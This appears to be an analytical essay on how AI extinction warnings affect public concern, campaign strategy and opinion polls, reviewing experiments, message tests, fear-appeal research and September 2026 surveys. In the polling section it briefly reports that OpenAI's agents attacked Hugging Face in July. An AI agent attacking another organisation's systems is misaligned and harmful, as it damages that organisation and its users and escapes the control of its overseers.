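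Participants in the first study rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and those in the third rated all three. The table shows how the group that read extinction headlines differed from the group that read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so they corrected their p-values for the number of tests.

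| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
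| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They do not seem to have reduced other worries, since only one of the seven results for immediate harm is negative. In the first study, the headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm, perhaps because a frightening story about AI makes people more suspicious of it in general.

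The one negative result came from the second study, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction. The larger third study found a slight rise, and a rough calculation from its published figures puts the true effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The experiments therefore make a large drop in concern very unlikely but do not rule out a small one. Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

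Participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely, regardless of what they had read. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact.

### Attention beyond the individual reader

These results refute the claim that someone who reads an extinction warning will care much less about bias or lost jobs. But participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show the effect of seeing such headlines for years. Participants could also rate every harm as highly as they liked, whereas an editor or a legislator has to choose which ones to prioritize.

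A further limit is that the comparison group read nothing, so comparisons with it cannot show what happens when stories about extinction replace stories about present harms. Suppose a newspaper runs eight stories a month about present harms, then replaces three of them with stories about extinction. Its readers may become less worried about present harms because they read less about them, even if the extinction stories themselves have no effect on that worry. Comparing the group that read about extinction with the group that read about immediate harms would capture this.

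*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, interprets the experiments similarly. It says they are evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument but do not settle how warnings of extinction affect institutional agendas, funding and the attention of regulators.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes further and calls the distraction claim largely unsupported. It relies partly on a late 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to those who worry about extinction than to those who focus on present harms. Grunewald looked at what had happened since extinction warnings became prominent that spring. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Online searches for prominent critics of present-day AI mostly held steady or rose. The Ford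 Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years.

The main evidence that existential risk crowds out other concerns about AI came from Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers had explained that these risks needed an international meeting, while other bodies were already working on bias and misinformation. Grunewald thought the summit was some evidence of crowding out, but weaker than the evidence against it from the executive order.

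All of these trends are hard to interpret because interest in AI of every kind was growing after ChatGPT came out. A foundation might spend $1 million a year on AI, with $800,000 going to present harms, and a few years later spend $3 million, with $1.5 million going to present harms. Funding for present harms would have nearly doubled, but it would have reached $2.4 million if its share had stayed the same. Grunewald's figures can't rule out that kind of loss. They also cover less than a year, and no comparable analysis seems to exist for the period since.

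### The case for talking about jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could cause human extinction but think campaigners should mostly talk about something else. They point out that voters rank AI well below other problems, and that lobbyists and officials tend to decide an issue when the public isn't pressing for action. They think three years of prominent extinction warnings have not produced the public pressure needed for strong regulation.

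They offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death and dismiss them defensively. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage more with information that relates to their own lives, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

Harms that affect people's daily lives don't have these disadvantages. In the group's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even around the 2023 summit, but searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when news spread of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws passed in response to such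 cases, such as requirements for independent audits or testing before release, would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

The four authors are not neutral. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk, one for the campaign agency Blue State, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. But campaigners have a practical reason to find out which messages work, and people who believe in extinction risk would hardly want to find that warnings about it fail.

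The psychological part of the argument is the weakest. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate in the case of AI. A project involving 21 laboratories also failed to reproduce one of the classic results of the theory about reminders of death. And fear of mass death has mobilised people before, as when the nuclear freeze campaign drew perhaps a million people to a demonstration in New York in June 1982. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many people then remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima, so nuclear war didn't feel abstract. If they are right, a warning of mass death can still work when people can picture it.

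Their strongest evidence is a message test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The team wrote 18 messages, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

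A test like this ranks messages but doesn't measure how well any of them works. If the jobs message would persuade 12 percent of people to sign a petition, the extinction message 10 percent, and the others something in between, the extinction message would rank last but work nearly as well as the jobs message. All six themes might also persuade almost nobody. Respondents predicted their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they signed anything.

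Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about extinction. In the mental-health theme, one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, scored badly enough to lower the whole theme's average. Without it, the average rose to zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. Poor wording could have lowered the extinction messages' scores too.

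Concern about jobs does not easily become political either. In the team's focus groups, people who cared deeply about losing work rarely connected it with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Two California laws allow a small comparison of the two approaches. In autumn 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which is mainly about catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. Concern about children helped to pass the chatbot law, but SB 53 also passed, without a mass movement behind it. The chatbot law also requires none of the testing before release that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for. They had warned that campaigns about present harms could stall at narrow measures.

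Their strategy also conflicts with the accuracy argument for alarming language, since it asks campaigners who mainly fear extinction to talk about jobs.

FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a research-based guide for campaigners, also recommends less alarm. It advises them to start by explaining in plain terms how AI works, because people who don't understand this find it hard to see regulation as necessary. The research behind the guide involved 8,255 Americans between December 2022 and August 2024, according to the institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). It covered AI's effects on society in general, so it doesn't establish how best to talk about extinction.

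### What an article about AI's risks can do

A survey experiment published in the journal Science Communication in 2025 suggests that a detailed account of ordinary harms can shift opinion substantially. In May 2024, some respondents read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health care, jobs, education and public safety. Others read an equally long one on its risks in the same areas, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write. A comparison group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

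| Change on a seven-point scale | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will improve daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Belief that benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no significant change | +0.21 |

The article about risks had the larger effect, but it changed what people expected from AI far more than it changed their demand for regulation. Since even the strongest effect on regulation was only a fifth of a point, a campaign could make people much gloomier about AI without gaining many supporters for a law. (The published text gives identical figures for the second and third rows, so one pair may be a copying error.)

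The true effects may also be smaller. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply that rule to the comparison group, which had no article to read. That left 1,330 people in the comparison group, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. If the three groups started out equal in size, the rule removed more than a third of each article group, so the study compared more patient readers with an unfiltered group. The comparison between the two articles is fairer because the same rule applied to both. It shows a gap of 1.2 points in how people expected AI to affect daily life.

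None of the articles mentioned extinction, so the experiment can't show whether concrete harms move people more than extinction does. An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used a one-sentence message saying that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read it, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who read no message. Pictures of menacing AIs from films made no difference. A sentence is much weaker than an article, so the difference between the two experiments' results may have nothing to do with extinction.

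Hoes and Gilardi came closer to measuring action. Their first study also asked participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article discusses only the ratings. They have published the data, so other researchers could check whether the extinction headlines produced more signatures than the headlines about immediate harms.

### Fear and something to do about it

Psychologists have studied fear appeals, messages that describe a threat in order to change behaviour, since the 1950s. In an influential model from 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people first judge whether the threat is serious and likely to affect them, and ignore the message if it isn't. Otherwise, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who think so try to reduce the danger, while the rest try to reduce their fear,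 for example by denying the threat or dismissing the person who described it.

A smoker who sees a frightening advertisement can call a helpline and quit. Someone who hears that superintelligence may kill everyone can sign a petition or write to a representative, but neither is likely to change what happens. Witte's model predicts that many people in this position will stop listening, which fits the complaint that extinction warnings attract attention without producing action.

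The evidence supports a milder version of the model. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of 127 papers covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which means a typical person who got the frightening message would score higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could do something about the threat, and about half that, 0.21, when it didn't. The researchers found no conditions under which fear appeals reliably backfired.

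They also found that fear worked better for things people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than for things they have to keep doing. That might explain why a warning about AI can get people to sign a petition but not keep them active in a movement. This is only an analogy, because most of the studies were about health, where the person who acts is also the one who benefits. Campaigners against dangerous AI have to persuade people to act for a result that depends on millions of others.

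*Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu and colleagues, 2024) studied a problem that is more like AI in this respect. The researchers tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a gloomy account of what climate change will do, designed to provoke negative emotions. It increased sharing of climate information on social media by 12.1 percent, more than any other. But participants could also do a tedious task, searching pages of numbers, and a tree was planted for each page they finished. None of the 11 messages and exercises increased their effort on this task, and the gloomy message reduced it.

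If AI warnings work the same way, a campaigner who counts online shares would conclude that the most frightening version works best, but shares would be a poor guide to how many people will attend a meeting or change their vote. However, searching for numbers is not a political act, and someone alarmed about the climate might reasonably consider the task a waste of time.

Research on efficacy and AI has barely begun. *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* reports two experiments in which telling people that scientists agreed about socially beneficial AI indirectly raised support for AI research. Hope played a larger part in this effect among people who thought scientists could work together effectively. The messages contained no threat, so the experiments don't show whether confidence in scientists would make an extinction warning more effective.

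### Polls after the warnings of September 2026

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September and Amodei's essay four days later gave extinction warnings more publicity than they had received in years. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk of this and 26 percent a moderate one. Forty-eight percent favoured a pause in AI development, while 31 percent wanted development to continue.

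The Express Tribune's headline *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is accurate, but there is a majority only if people who chose "moderate" are counted. Only 37 percent saw the risk as significant or worse. The answers of the 17 percent are also hard to take literally. If one in six American adults really expected AI to destroy humanity, protests would surely be larger, unless those people had also given up hope of preventing it.

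CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, based on a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

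These figures show that many Americans were worried in September 2026, but not whether the warnings had made them more worried. Showing that would require a result from the same question asked shortly before the warnings, and none of these three results comes with one. Comparing polls that asked different questions can suggest either a rise or a fall. In 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about losing control of AI at around 60 percent in various surveys, so Quinnipiac's 73 percent looks like a rise. But in April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, YouGov found that 58 percent of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, which makes Politico's 48 percent look like a fall.

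Earlier surveys that repeated their questions do not suggest that the public is growing steadily more afraid. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits, with trends similar to those in their 2022 survey. The sociologist Jason Jones has surveyed Americans daily since April 2024 on whether they support further development of AI. *Americans' Support for AI Development* reports that support rose modestly over the first year, even though campaigners warned of extinction throughout.

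A daily survey is well suited to showing whether one week's news changed opinion, but the one in *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024, since updated) is small. It had 8,551 respondents over 766 days up to the end of May 2026, or about 11 a day. At that rate, comparing the month before Coxon's resignation with the month after would mean comparing two groups of about 335 people. On a yes-or-no question, this would reliably detect only changes of about 11 percentage points or more.

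Even a clear jump in concern would be hard to attribute to the warnings. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and investigators' accounts of the attack were still recent news. CNN published its story about the Chinese ship on 18 September, before Quinnipiac's interviews began. Someone who told Quinnipiac that AI threatened human survival might have been thinking of any of these. A survey already under way on 8 September would help, because researchers could compare people who answered just before Coxon's announcement with people who answered just after it, when little else had changed.

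Both CBS News and Quinnipiac found that Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. The polls were taken during a month full of extinction warnings, so if such warnings drew attention away from nearer dangers, the effect would likely have shown. Without an earlier baseline, this is weak evidence that they don't, but it agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

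Expressing concern about AI when a pollster asks is also different from exerting the pressure that Trippenbach and colleagues want. In their 2025 survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A voter who tells Quinnipiac that AI threatens human survival can still choose a candidate based on food prices.
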